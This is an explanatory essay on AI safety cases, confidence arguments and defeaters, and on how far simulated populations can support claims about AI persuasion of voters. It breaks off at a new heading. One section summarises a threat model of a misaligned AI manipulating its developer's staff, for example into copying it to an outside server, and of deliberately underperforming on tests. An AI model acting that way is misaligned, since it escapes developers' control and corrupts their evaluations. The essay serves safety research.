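# Simulation-based evidence in AI safety cases: confidence arguments, defeaters and the case of AI persuasion

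## Safety cases, their notations and evidence from simulation models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military aircraft. Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have begun to adapt the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests of the system itself, but such tests cannot measure some harms. For example, researchers cannot rerun a national election with and without a persuasive chatbot to measure its effect. A developer may instead cite results from a simulation model, a computer program that calculates how people would respond under stated assumptions. How far those results can support a claim of safety depends on how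 the argument accounts for doubt and on what kind of evidence a simulation provides.

### How the method reached frontier AI

Writers on engineering and AI take their definition of a safety case from British defence procurement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a specified application and environment. The evidence may include "factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information", so the definition does not exclude simulation output. The Ministry also expects project teams to begin the safety case at the concept stage, when they set requirements, and to continue it through design, manufacture and service.

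Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, link the spread of safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics objected that detailed design rules gave firms little reason to assess the safety of the whole plant. Under a safety case, by contrast, a system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues proposed that AI developers write safety cases before major decisions, above all before releasing a model. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing risk. The simplest AI safety case is an "inability argument", which uses capability tests as evidence that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

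In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York, a long-standing centre of safety case research, argue that the AI literature has adopted the term "safety case" but neglected much of the practice. Their main criticism is that AI safety cases mostly argue after development that testers found nothing dangerous. An aircraft is safe to fly, they write, because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. They also object to how some of the arguments are built, citing a published template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. AI authors justify using safety cases by their record in other industries, but that justification, they argue, holds only if the AI field also adopts the techniques behind the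 record.

The Ministry's procedure bears out the criticism about timing, but the problem is not limited to AI. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists after-the-fact assurance among the weaknesses of current practice in general, along with confirmation bias and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise. The evidence for safety cases is also weaker than the argument from other industries suggests. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. For evidence from simulations, the complaint about missing arguments matters more than the one about timing, because most of the doubt about a simulation result is about whether it supports the claim.

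### One fragment in two notations

Large safety cases contain hundreds of claims, so engineers draw them as diagrams. In an invented example, a pharmacy chain wants to put a chatbot on its website, and one branch of its safety case concerns dosage advice.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language that dates from the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its elements. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is at the top of the branch and states a claim, such as "At most one answer in a thousand contains dangerous dosage advice." A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram below the goal, describes the reasoning, such as "Argument over prescription and non-prescription medicines." Two further goals below the strategy state the same limit for each class of medicine. Each has a solution under it, a circle that refers to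 a piece of evidence, here a test report on ten thousand graded answers of which three were dangerous. The remaining elements are drawn at the side. A context lists the medicines that the chain sells. An assumption is a statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported, such as "Customers' questions resemble the test questions." A justification explains a choice, such as splitting the argument by class of medicine.

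In GSN, a solution is only a pointer to evidence, worded as a noun phrase, so the goal above it must state what the evidence is meant to prove. The arrow joining the goal to the solution represents the strong claim that the evidence is sufficient to establish the goal. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that drawing such a diagram does not make the argument true. Authors can defend an arrow by marking it with a small black square, called an assurance claim point, which refers the reader to a separate argument for trusting it.

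Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a London safety consultancy. The same branch begins with the same sentence, now called a claim. An argument node between the claim and its two subclaims contains the author's explanation of why the subclaims are enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) sort such steps into five standard types in templates for systems that contain machine learning. The split by class of medicine is a "decomposition". Its author must also support a side claim that the two classes cover everything the chain sells and that a limit that holds for each also holds for the total. At the bottom, an "evidence incorporation" step joins each subclaim to an evidence node that refers to the test report. In that step's argument node, the author explains why ten thousand graded answers are evidence about the answers customers will get. In a third type, "substitution",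 the author replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. A safety case that uses simulated people in place of real ones includes a substitution, with the side claim that the two are equivalent for the case's purpose.

Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* makes the argument node optional where the step is straightforward, and GSN also permits a direct arrow from goal to solution. These rules permit the cyberattack template that Feakins and colleagues criticise. The template's fault, if it is one, is that its claim is too large to link to the evidence without an explicit argument.

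Two further approaches require more from the author of a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) develops CAE into a stricter method in which the subclaims should guarantee the claim above them and the author must search for doubts. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) sets out eliminative argumentation for safety arguments. This method builds confidence in a claim by listing the reasons it could be false and removing them one by one.

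### Gaps in knowledge and reasons for doubt

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in some part of a safety argument. For example, someone who buys a used car without its service history may have no evidence that the gearbox is worn but can't rule it out. The University of York's *assurance deficits* lists four ways to manage such a gap: change the system, restrict its use, obtain the missing information or accept the risk. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose discussing confidence in a separate document, the confidence argument, so that the safety argument stays readable.

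A defeater is more specific than a deficit. It is a stated reason for doubt, which may be true or false. Goodenough and colleagues explain the three kinds of defeater with an example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British citizen.

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, he is not British, wherever he was born.
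- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. If both his parents were foreigners with no settled status in Bermuda, birth there does not make him British. He may still be British by another route, but the argument no longer shows it.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. If Harry was in fact born in London, the premise is false, although the conclusion may well be true.

For test results, Goodenough and colleagues give undermining defeaters that any engineer will recognise: the method of telling success from failure was wrong, or the results belong to another version of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby, in their 2020 paper, name only rebutting and undercutting defeaters and count weak evidence among the undercutting ones. The three-way division is more useful for simulations. A bug in the program undermines the result, because the number is not what the model's assumptions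 imply. A flawless program built on an unrealistic picture of people leaves the number intact and undercuts the step from the number to the world. The two faults need quite different remedies. (What an unresolved defeater does to the claims above it is a matter on which the methods differ.)

### Simulation models and simulated people

Suppose the pharmacy chain also wants to claim that at most ten customers a year will take a dangerous dose because of the chatbot. Tests of the chatbot cannot settle this, since the answer depends on what customers do with bad advice. The chain therefore builds a simulation model. In its simplest form the model is a single multiplication:

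people harmed per year = customers × share who ask × rate of dangerous answers × share who act on the answer

The model assumes 100,000 customers, of whom 20 per cent ask a question each year. One answer in a thousand is dangerous, and 20 per cent of the customers who ask act on the answer without reading the leaflet. The result is 100,000 × 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 4, so the claim appears to hold. But only the rate of dangerous answers has any basis in the test reports. The modeller guessed both 20 per cent shares, and if 60 per cent of the customers who ask act on the answer without reading the leaflet, the result is 12 and the claim fails.

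Real customers also talk to one another. An agent-based model represents each person as a separate agent with rules for how it behaves and responds to others, and a computer calculates what the whole population does. The economist Thomas Schelling published a famous early example in 1971. His simulated households moved only when too few of their neighbours were of their own kind, yet sharply divided neighbourhoods appeared even when no household wanted them. In the pharmacy model, agents might pass the chatbot's answers on to relatives. The calculation would then be too long to do by hand, and the result may surprise the person who wrote the rules. A societal model of persuasion is a simulation of this general kind, with many interacting people, used to estimate effects on a whole population.

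In an LLM-simulated population, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, plays each person. The modeller describes a customer, say a retired teacher of 68 who takes tablets for blood pressure, gives the LLM the advice that this customer received, and records the reply as the customer's reaction. These agents can respond to ordinary language, which written rules handle badly, but the crucial assumption is no longer visible. In a rule-based model, a reviewer can find the figure of 20 per cent, dispute it and change it to 60. An LLM-simulated population has no such figure to change, because the share who follow bad advice is a result of the run. Its users assume instead that the LLM answers as people of that description would act.

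### Verification, calibration and validation

Modellers check their work in three ways, which are easy to confuse. Shapiro, Mesmer and colleagues (2021) describe two of them for engineered products in general: verification determines whether a product meets its stated requirements, and validation determines whether it will do its job in the world. For a simulation model, verification means checking that the code does what the modeller intended. A reviewer who repeats the multiplication above and also gets 4 has verified that small model, but has not checked whether it is right about customers.

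Calibration means fitting the model's parameters to data. If the pharmacy chain had previously run a telephone advice line with the same rate of dangerous answers, and hospitals had recorded four poisonings a year from it, the modeller could adjust the two unknown shares until the model reproduced that figure. It would do so if 20 per cent of customers asked and 20 per cent acted on the answer, but also if 10 per cent asked and 40 per cent acted, because the data determine only the product of the two shares. If the chatbot is more convenient than the telephone, so that 30 per cent of customers ask, the model in which 20 per cent act predicts 6 people harmed a year and the model in which 40 per cent act predicts 12. These predictions fall on opposite sides of the limit of ten, even though both models fit the past data perfectly.

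Validation means checking the model's output, for a stated purpose, against the part of the world it is meant to represent. A comparison with poisonings in a town where the chatbot was already in use would count, provided those figures were not used to fit the model. The match with the telephone line does not count, because the modeller tuned the model to produce it. A model may be good enough to show which group of customers is most at risk and still be useless for deciding whether the yearly total stays below ten. Validation also requires judgement calls, as Shapiro and colleagues observe of engineered products.

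### Observations and the consequences of assumptions

Bloomfield and Rushby describe evidence as a pointer to "some observation or experiment in the world". The pharmacy's test reports fit that description. Testers put questions to the actual chatbot, and if it had been worse, they would probably have counted more than three dangerous answers in ten thousand. The simulation result, by contrast, records the consequences of the modeller's assumptions. If real customers were far more trusting than the modeller supposed, the model would still have returned 4. In a model with random elements, a thousand further runs would narrow the scatter around the result but would not change the assumed 20 per cent.

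The distinction between the test reports and the simulation is not completely sharp, because the reports also rest on an assumption, that customers' questions resemble the test questions, and one of the simulation's inputs comes from observation. But the chain can check the assumption behind the tests by looking at a sample of real questions. If that assumption proves wrong, the reports still provide true information about the chatbot, whereas an unvalidated model whose central assumption proves wrong may provide none about customers. The diagram shows both kinds of evidence the same way, as a circle at the end of an arrow that represents the claim that the evidence is sufficient.

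Philosophers of science dispute whether a simulation is closer to an experiment or to an argument. Wendy Parker (2009), in *Does Matter Really Matter?*, holds that a simulation study is an experiment on a physical system, the programmed computer, because the researcher sets it up, intervenes on it and observes what happens. On her account, whether the findings carry over to a target depends on whether the computer and the target are alike in the respects relevant to the question, and not simply on whether they are made of the same material. Claus Beisbart and John Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, argue that simulations using random draws, as agent-based models usually do, are inferences that a computer carries out from the modeller's premises. The results can surprise a modeller who could not have done the calculation by hand, but they cannot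 go beyond what the premises imply. An experiment's results can go beyond the experimenter's assumptions because they depend on how the world is. On either view, a safety case has to justify relying on the simulation, whether by giving grounds for thinking that the program and the population are relevantly alike or by supporting the model's premises. In the pharmacy's case, both justifications require the same missing fact, the share of customers who act on a wrong answer.

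## Where a societal model enters a persuasion safety case

A persuasion safety case is an argument that releasing an AI model will not change people's opinions on a scale that does unacceptable harm. Researchers can measure how far one conversation with the model moves one person, but the safety case concerns a whole population over weeks or months. In that time people talk to one another and hear from rival campaigns, and some return to the chatbot while others never open it. A developer who argues from single conversations to an electorate has to address these factors, and a societal model is one way to do so.

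A model's capability alone does not determine how much harm it does. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) observes that work on frontier AI safety cases examines what a model can do in isolation from any particular deployment. It discusses a published threshold for biological risk, which a model crosses if it significantly helps a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. Harm would also require a non-expert with hostile intentions and the resources to act on the model's advice, and testing the model measures neither. The effect of a persuasive model also depends on its deployment. A mediocre persuader inside an app that half the electorate uses every day might change more votes than a superb one that few people use.

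### What the experiments measure

Some of the strongest evidence on single conversations comes from four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. (The paper first appeared in June 2026 under the title *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.)

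In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with a human or AI persuader, or with a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. Conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants then rated the position again. The persuasive effect is the difference in the second rating between people who talked to a persuader and people who had the neutral chat, adjusted for the first rating.

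The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers, who had previously held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 7.2 for the tournament performers, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for the ordinary workers. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. These debaters then raised agreement by 9.7 points, still about 4 less than the AI.

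The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the effect closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. A safety case therefore cannot treat persuasive power as a fixed property of a model. A messaging app that cuts replies to 50 words would weaken it, and a simulation that ignores message length would miss the difference.

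A fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers increased them by about 7 pence.

These results came from systems including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a developer whose model performs at that level can hardly make the easiest argument, that its model is unable to persuade. The developer has to argue instead that the effect on the population will be small even though the effect on individuals is large.

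### From a conversation to an electorate

Such an argument includes how persuasive effects fade over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no remaining effect on donations.

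A six-week election campaign would end between the two measurements. If the effect faded at a constant rate over ten months, about 10 of the 13 points would remain after six weeks. If nearly all the fading happened in the first two weeks, about 2 would remain. Both paths fit the two measurements.

The simplest estimate for a whole electorate resembles the pharmacy's multiplication:

change in vote share = share of voters who talk to the model × share of those who change their vote × share of changes that last until polling day

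Suppose that 10 per cent of voters have one such conversation, that 5 per cent of them change their vote in the direction the model argues for, and that half of the changes last. The lasting shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point. If 50 per cent of voters have the conversation, it is 1.25 points. All of these inputs are guesses. Even the 5 per cent is a guess, because the experiments measured agreement with a policy, not votes. A rise of 13 points on that scale does not mean that 13 per cent of people would vote differently, since many voters who come to agree more with a policy stay with their party.

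The multiplication also leaves out interactions between people. A persuaded voter may persuade a neighbour, or the neighbour may talk them out of it. Someone who uses a chatbot daily may have forty conversations during a campaign, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future work whether repetition sustains or compounds the effect. Rival campaigns may use equally persuasive models, so their effects partly cancel. A conversation with an AI may also replace an evening of partisan television, in which case the net effect is the difference between the effects of the two.

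Hackenburg and colleagues themselves caution that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach may matter more than skill. Their participants were volunteers in a paid study, and 14 minutes of sustained text conversation is hard to reproduce outside one. Both points suggest that a real campaign would have a smaller effect than the experiments imply, but neither gives a number to multiply by.

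A field experiment would fill some of the gaps. Researchers could give a random sample of voters access to the model during a real campaign and compare their votes with everyone else's. But voters with access would talk to voters without it, which would make the model's effect harder to measure. To avoid this, researchers would have to randomise whole towns or regions. Either design would also expose real voters to the risk that the safety case is supposed to rule out. The developer needs an answer before release, when a simulation is attractive because it can include networks, repetition and rival messages at no risk to anyone.

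### A safety case for manipulation inside a company

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) presents a template for a manipulation safety case, but for a different threat. In that threat, a model's goals conflict with its developer's, and the model manipulates the developer's staff. For example, it might persuade an employee to copy it to an outside server. The paper's inability argument has a direct and an indirect version.

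The direct version relies on tests that approximate the real setting. Since developers usually train their models not to manipulate people, testers may first have to undo that training, or use a version that never had it, to see what the model can do. Dassanayake and colleagues' example of a passing result is 99 per cent confidence that the model succeeds at each task less than 0.1 per cent of the time. To meet this demanding standard, a developer would need about 4,600 independent attempts at each task without a single success. Dassanayake and colleagues also hold that evaluations of manipulation, unlike many others, are realistic only if they include human participants.

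In the indirect version, the developer argues that the model lacks a skill that manipulation requires. The candidate skills are knowledge of its own situation, long-term planning and an understanding of what people believe and want. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this version weaker because it assumes that the list of skills covers every way a model might manipulate someone. Both versions also fail if the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does badly (sandbagging).

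Little of this carries over to elections. Inside a company, the harm is an identifiable act by one of a limited number of people, and a single success may be enough, so it is sensible to require a very low success rate per attempt. In an election, the harm would be the sum of many small changes, most of them harmless in isolation. A frontier model would also fail the test if the task were to change someone's mind about a policy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of the people who at first opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. The requirement for human participants does apply to elections, and an LLM-simulated electorate does not meet it.

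### Warning lines and simulated voters

A published risk assessment has nevertheless already drawn partly on simulated voters. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets a "yellow line", an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, at a persuasion success rate above 60 per cent. A conversation counts as a success if the listener moves even one point in the intended direction on a ten-point scale, so the rate cannot be compared with the average shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues report.

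Shanghai AI Lab tested models on 8,913 human participants and, separately, on a simulated voter played by OpenAI's model o4-mini. The topics were the same, among them nuclear power and a ban on disposable plastics, and the simulated voter's starting opinions followed the distribution found among the human participants. For the nine models that appear in both sets of results, the success rates were:

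| Persuading model | With human participants | With the simulated voter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the yellow line with human participants, but seven of the nine did with the simulated voter. In a second simulated test, on ballot measures, 20 of the 23 models and settings crossed it, though only nine exceeded 80 per cent, fewer than the laboratory's summary suggests. The laboratory attributes its placement of most models in the yellow zone to their influence on humans, but by its own figures that placement depends largely on the simulated voter.

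Shanghai AI Lab acknowledges that LLM voters are easier to persuade than people and warns against using them directly as stand-ins. It also sees potential in the method, because success rates with people and with LLM voters follow a similar trend, so researchers might be able to correct for the difference. The table gives limited support to this idea. The best and worst persuaders are the same in both columns, but GPT-4o is second from the bottom with people and second from the top with the simulated voter. No single correction factor would work for both GPT-4o, whose success rate more than doubles with the simulated voter, and o4-mini, whose rate barely changes.

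In the February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the simulated tests to ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success rates ranged from 82 to 99 per cent for reversing the simulated voter's attitude and from 65 to 94 per cent on ballot measures. By the 2025 standard, all ten models crossed the yellow line in both tests. However, the update only summarises the earlier experiment on people. The higher rates therefore show that newer models are better at persuading an LLM, but not how much better they have become at persuading humans.

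Shanghai AI Lab uses a "red line" to mark risks it considers intolerable, in this case severe or autonomous mass manipulation. In its 2025 report, the lab concluded that its tests could not fully assess this risk because each consisted of one short session. It called for long-term tests with many agents and for tests in real deployments. Single short sessions are also insufficient for an election safety case, which needs evidence about many people over a long period.

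Rules and company policies vary in how they treat persuasion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that its signatories commit to assess. It lists simulations as an example of an evaluation method, but that does not settle how much an unvalidated simulation can prove. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and chose to address it through its rules on model behaviour and political use, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. No published persuasion safety case appears to cite a societal simulation as evidence, though developers keep many of their safety documents private.

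### An invented election case

The following safety case is therefore invented, as are its numbers. A developer wants to release a model called M some months before a national election. One branch of its safety case contains three claims and a piece of evidence, listed here from the top of the diagram to the bottom:

- **C0, the top claim:** releasing M creates no unacceptable risk to the election.
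- **C2, the useful claim:** M would shift vote intention by less than 1 percentage point over six weeks.
- **C1, the measured claim:** in 100 runs with 10,000 LLM-driven agents, the 95th percentile of the shift was 0.7 points.
- **E1, the evidence:** the simulation report. Nobody has compared the simulation with real changes of opinion.

The terms "measured claim" and "useful claim" come from Assurance 2.0. A measured claim states what the evidence shows, and a useful claim states what the developer takes that evidence to mean for the safety argument.

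The agents are LLM-simulated voters, each with contacts with whom it discusses politics. Each simulated week, some talk to M, some see messages from the rival campaigns, and all report how they intend to vote. The developer simulates the same agents with and without M, and the shift is the difference in a candidate's share after six weeks. In 95 of the 100 runs, the shift was no more than 0.7 points.

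The step from E1 to C1 is fairly safe, because it needs only verification. The step from C2 to C0 would be hard to justify even if the simulation were perfect. If one voter in a hundred moves from candidate A to candidate B, the gap between them changes by two points, so a shift just under the limit could decide a close election. C0 also covers harms that vote intention does not capture, such as false information about where to vote.

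The step from C1 to C2 extends the argument from the simulation to real voters. The 95th percentile of 0.7 points describes only the variation between the 100 runs. It does not give 95 per cent confidence that the real shift will stay below 0.7 points, because every run assumes that the LLM is about as easy to persuade as a real voter. If real voters were one and a half times as easy to persuade and the total shift grew in proportion, the 0.7 would become 1.05, and C2 would be false.

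The developer might reply that the error is probably in the other direction, since Shanghai AI Lab found LLM voters easier to persuade than people. If that holds for the agents in E1, then 0.7 points overstates the danger and C2 is safer than it appears. The reply has some merit, but the laboratory's comparison involved one LLM in single conversations, and the safety margin almost vanished when o4-mini was the persuader. How persuadable an LLM is also depends on its training. Liu and colleagues trained two LLMs to resist persuasion, using records of human behaviour, and cut the average shift by about 60 per cent in one and about half in the other. The retrained models moved by 1.3 and 1.7 points on the ten-point scale, whereas the human participants of 2025 had moved by about 2, although the sets of persuaders differed somewhat. If the agents in E1 were like the more resistant of these models,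 the developer could report 0.7 points for a model that would move real voters by more than 1.

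## The view that an explicit confidence argument can license the evidence

Hawkins and colleagues argued in 2011 that a developer may rely on imperfect evidence such as E1 in a safety case if a separate argument gives good reasons to trust it. Their examples come from engineering, where flawed evidence is normal. Testers choose cases that miss part of a requirement, follow the procedure carelessly or test the wrong version of a component. If only perfect evidence counted, nobody could write a safety case, so Hawkins and colleagues ask authors to find the gaps in their knowledge, called assurance deficits, and manage them until overall confidence is acceptable.

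Hawkins and colleagues also ask authors to keep the safety argument separate from the confidence argument. Most authors mix claims about the product with claims about the people and procedures behind the evidence, and include anything that might bear on safety. The resulting argument is unfocused, and its weak points are easy to overlook. Under the stricter proposed rule, every goal in the safety argument must be a claim about the system or its parts, with a direct role in the causal chain that leads to a hazard. Reasons for trusting the evidence go into the confidence argument.

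Under this rule, the developer in the election case would delete C1, because it only reports what the simulation produced, and Hawkins and colleagues allow the contents of a report to appear only in a solution or a context. C2 satisfies the rule because it is a claim about the model M, so the developer would connect it directly to E1. The confidence argument attached to that one arrow would then have to justify the whole step from simulated voters to real ones.

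### Assertions and their defence

Every link in a GSN diagram is an assertion that someone may doubt. The author marks a link with an assurance claim point, the small black square mentioned earlier, and writes a confidence argument for it. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three kinds of assertion:

- An asserted inference is the assertion that the subclaims, if true, are enough to establish the claim above them. In the election case, the developer asserts that C2 is enough for C0.
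- An asserted context is the assertion that some background information is right for the argument. The developer might attach to C2 a forecast of how many voters will discuss politics with M.
- An asserted solution is the assertion that a piece of evidence is sufficient for the claim it supports, as E1 is supposed to be for C2.

The author has to defend each context and solution as both trustworthy and appropriate. Evidence is trustworthy if it is free from flaws, such as figures altered between the test and the report. It is appropriate if it is the right evidence for the claim. Hawkins and colleagues observe that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and they ask for both arguments explicitly so that authors pay attention to each. The current version of the notation lets authors mark the difference in the diagram, with one square on the circle that represents the evidence and another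 on the arrow.

A confidence argument should persuade a sceptical reader of three things:

1. There are grounds for thinking that the assertion is probably true.
2. The author has identified the assurance deficits that remain.
3. Those deficits are, in the paper's words, "insufficient to cause concern".

The grounds are mostly facts about how people produced the evidence, such as the test plan or the tools they used. The author keeps breaking each ground down until no reasonable observer would deny that the cited evidence counts in its favour. This requirement is modest, since evidence can count in favour of a claim and still leave it improbable.

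Hawkins and colleagues describe deficits as blind spots, places where nobody has looked. If nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, the safety case author should ask how likely an analysis would be to find one. A list of deficits directs the search for counter-evidence, which would otherwise have no limits.

To show that a deficit is acceptable, the author can argue that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the safety argument would change little if the assertion were wrong. The paper's text requires both, although its diagram requires only one. In the paper's example, a faulty word processor might have corrupted the design document for an insulin pump. The author argues that nobody has reported such faults, and that engineers will test the pump itself and so discover any error in the document. The second reason is much better, because it does not depend on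 someone having noticed and reported a fault.

### The confidence argument for E1

The election developer could write out the confidence argument as follows. The details are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Assertion | Grounds | Deficit | Reason to accept the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context: at most 10 per cent of voters will discuss politics with M | Usage records of the developer's earlier models | Use may surge before polling day | The developer can cap the number of political conversations |
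| Inference: if C2 is true, C0 is true | Recent elections were decided by far more than 2 points | C2 does not cover false information about where to vote | Another branch of the safety case covers it |
| Solution: E1 is trustworthy | A second team reran the program and got the same result | The simulated version of M may differ from the released one | The developer will repeat the runs with the final version |
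| Solution: E1 is appropriate for C2 | The simulated voters' starting opinions match a survey | Real voters may be easier to persuade than simulated ones | None available |

The first three rows describe ordinary engineering work. The developer knows how to improve any poor answers there and can do so before release, but the argument cannot proceed past the fourth row.

The grounds there give the simulation only weak support. A match with survey opinions shows that the simulated voters start with opinions like those of real voters, which most observers would count slightly in the simulation's favour. It doesn't show how far either group's opinions move after talking to M. The developer can also easily name the main deficit, and probably several others, such as the effects of repeated conversations and arguments between neighbours.

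The developer has no argument for the third requirement, that counter-evidence is unlikely to exist. Whether it holds depends on what a comparison with real voters would probably show, and the results from Shanghai AI Lab and from Liu and colleagues point in opposite directions. Nobody knows which group's simulated voters the agents in E1 resemble.

The alternative is to show that the safety argument is not sensitive to the error. If the shift is again proportional to persuadability, C2 fails once real voters are more than 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as easy to persuade as the agents, and an error of that size is entirely possible. E1 is also the only evidence for C2, since the safety case contains nothing like the engineers' tests of the finished pump.

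The exercise was still useful. The developer started with a general worry that simulated people are not real people, and a researcher could now design an experiment to test whether the ratio is above or below 1.43. The developer could also restrict the system's use, for example by postponing M's release until after the election. C2 would then hold for this election without E1.

### Drawing the challenges into the diagram

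People who write a confidence argument usually want the claim to stand. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) includes a "dialectic extension", which gives critics symbols for objecting. A critic can draw a dashed arrow, called a challenge, to any element or link in the diagram. The challenge starts from either a piece of counter-evidence or a claim, which then needs a supporting argument. If the challenge succeeds, a cross marks its target as defeated. Others can challenge the challenge, and if they defeat it, the cross is removed from the original target.

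The working group warns that critics can easily attack valid evidence when the fault lies in how the author used it. A reviewer could make this mistake with E1. Suppose the reviewer cites Liu and colleagues' results as a reason to think that LLMs can be harder to persuade than people. The reviewer should challenge the arrow between E1 and C2 and not put a cross over E1, since the simulation did produce a shift of 0.7 points. The developer might reply that the LLM behind the agents had no training in resisting persuasion, and might back this up with tests in which its views shifted as much as people's do in a single conversation. Without such tests, the developer would be answering the reviewer's evidence with an unsupported assertion.

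If the arrow is defeated, the working group leaves it to experts to judge what happens to C2 and suggests recording the reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram. In one of its examples, a goal loses one of its three supports and remains valid, though weaker. In another, a goal loses its only support, but the experts still consider it true, so it receives no cross. The authors would have to resolve the missing support in the final version. C2 could likewise go uncrossed for some time with nothing supporting it.

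A finished diagram may also contain defeaters that nobody has removed. The working group says these may represent residual doubts that the authors have accepted, but it sets no threshold for acceptance. It bases the decision to stop looking for challenges on completing a systematic process and on further expert judgement.

Hawkins, writing alone in 2025, moves the search for challenges into the drafting of the safety case. Authors often leave that search to reviewers, who see the document when the design is nearly fixed. In his method, the author writes one level of the argument, lists the significant ways it could be wrong and deals with them before starting the next level. Independent reviewers then look for anything the author has missed, and the search continues after the system enters use. The author can answer a challenge in five ways:

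- rebut it
- change the system or the argument
- supply a confidence argument
- supply an argument about how people will operate the system
- arrange to monitor the system in use

Hawkins's example is an insulin infusion pump. The first level of the argument covers three hazards from the manufacturer's list: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. But some patients had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps, which counts as counter-evidence. The author therefore adds the hazard to the list and a branch to the argument. Here the search for challenges changed what the safety case had to prove, which a confidence argument written afterwards might not have done.

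In the election case, timing would matter most. If the developer had asked how C2 could be false before building the simulation, the persuadability of real voters would have been an obvious concern, and there would still have been time to plan an experiment with people. Once E1 is finished and the release date is near, most of the five answers are weak. The developer has no data for a rebuttal, and the confidence argument stalls as before. Monitoring is less suitable for an election than for a pump, because opinion polls might reveal a shift but it would be hard to show that M caused it, and the votes may already have been cast. The remaining answer is to change the system, for example by preventing M from arguing for or against candidates during the campaign.

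Hawkins has illustrated the method only on this simple pump. He leaves applying it to complex systems, and having independent developers assess it, for future work.

### Simulations of cells

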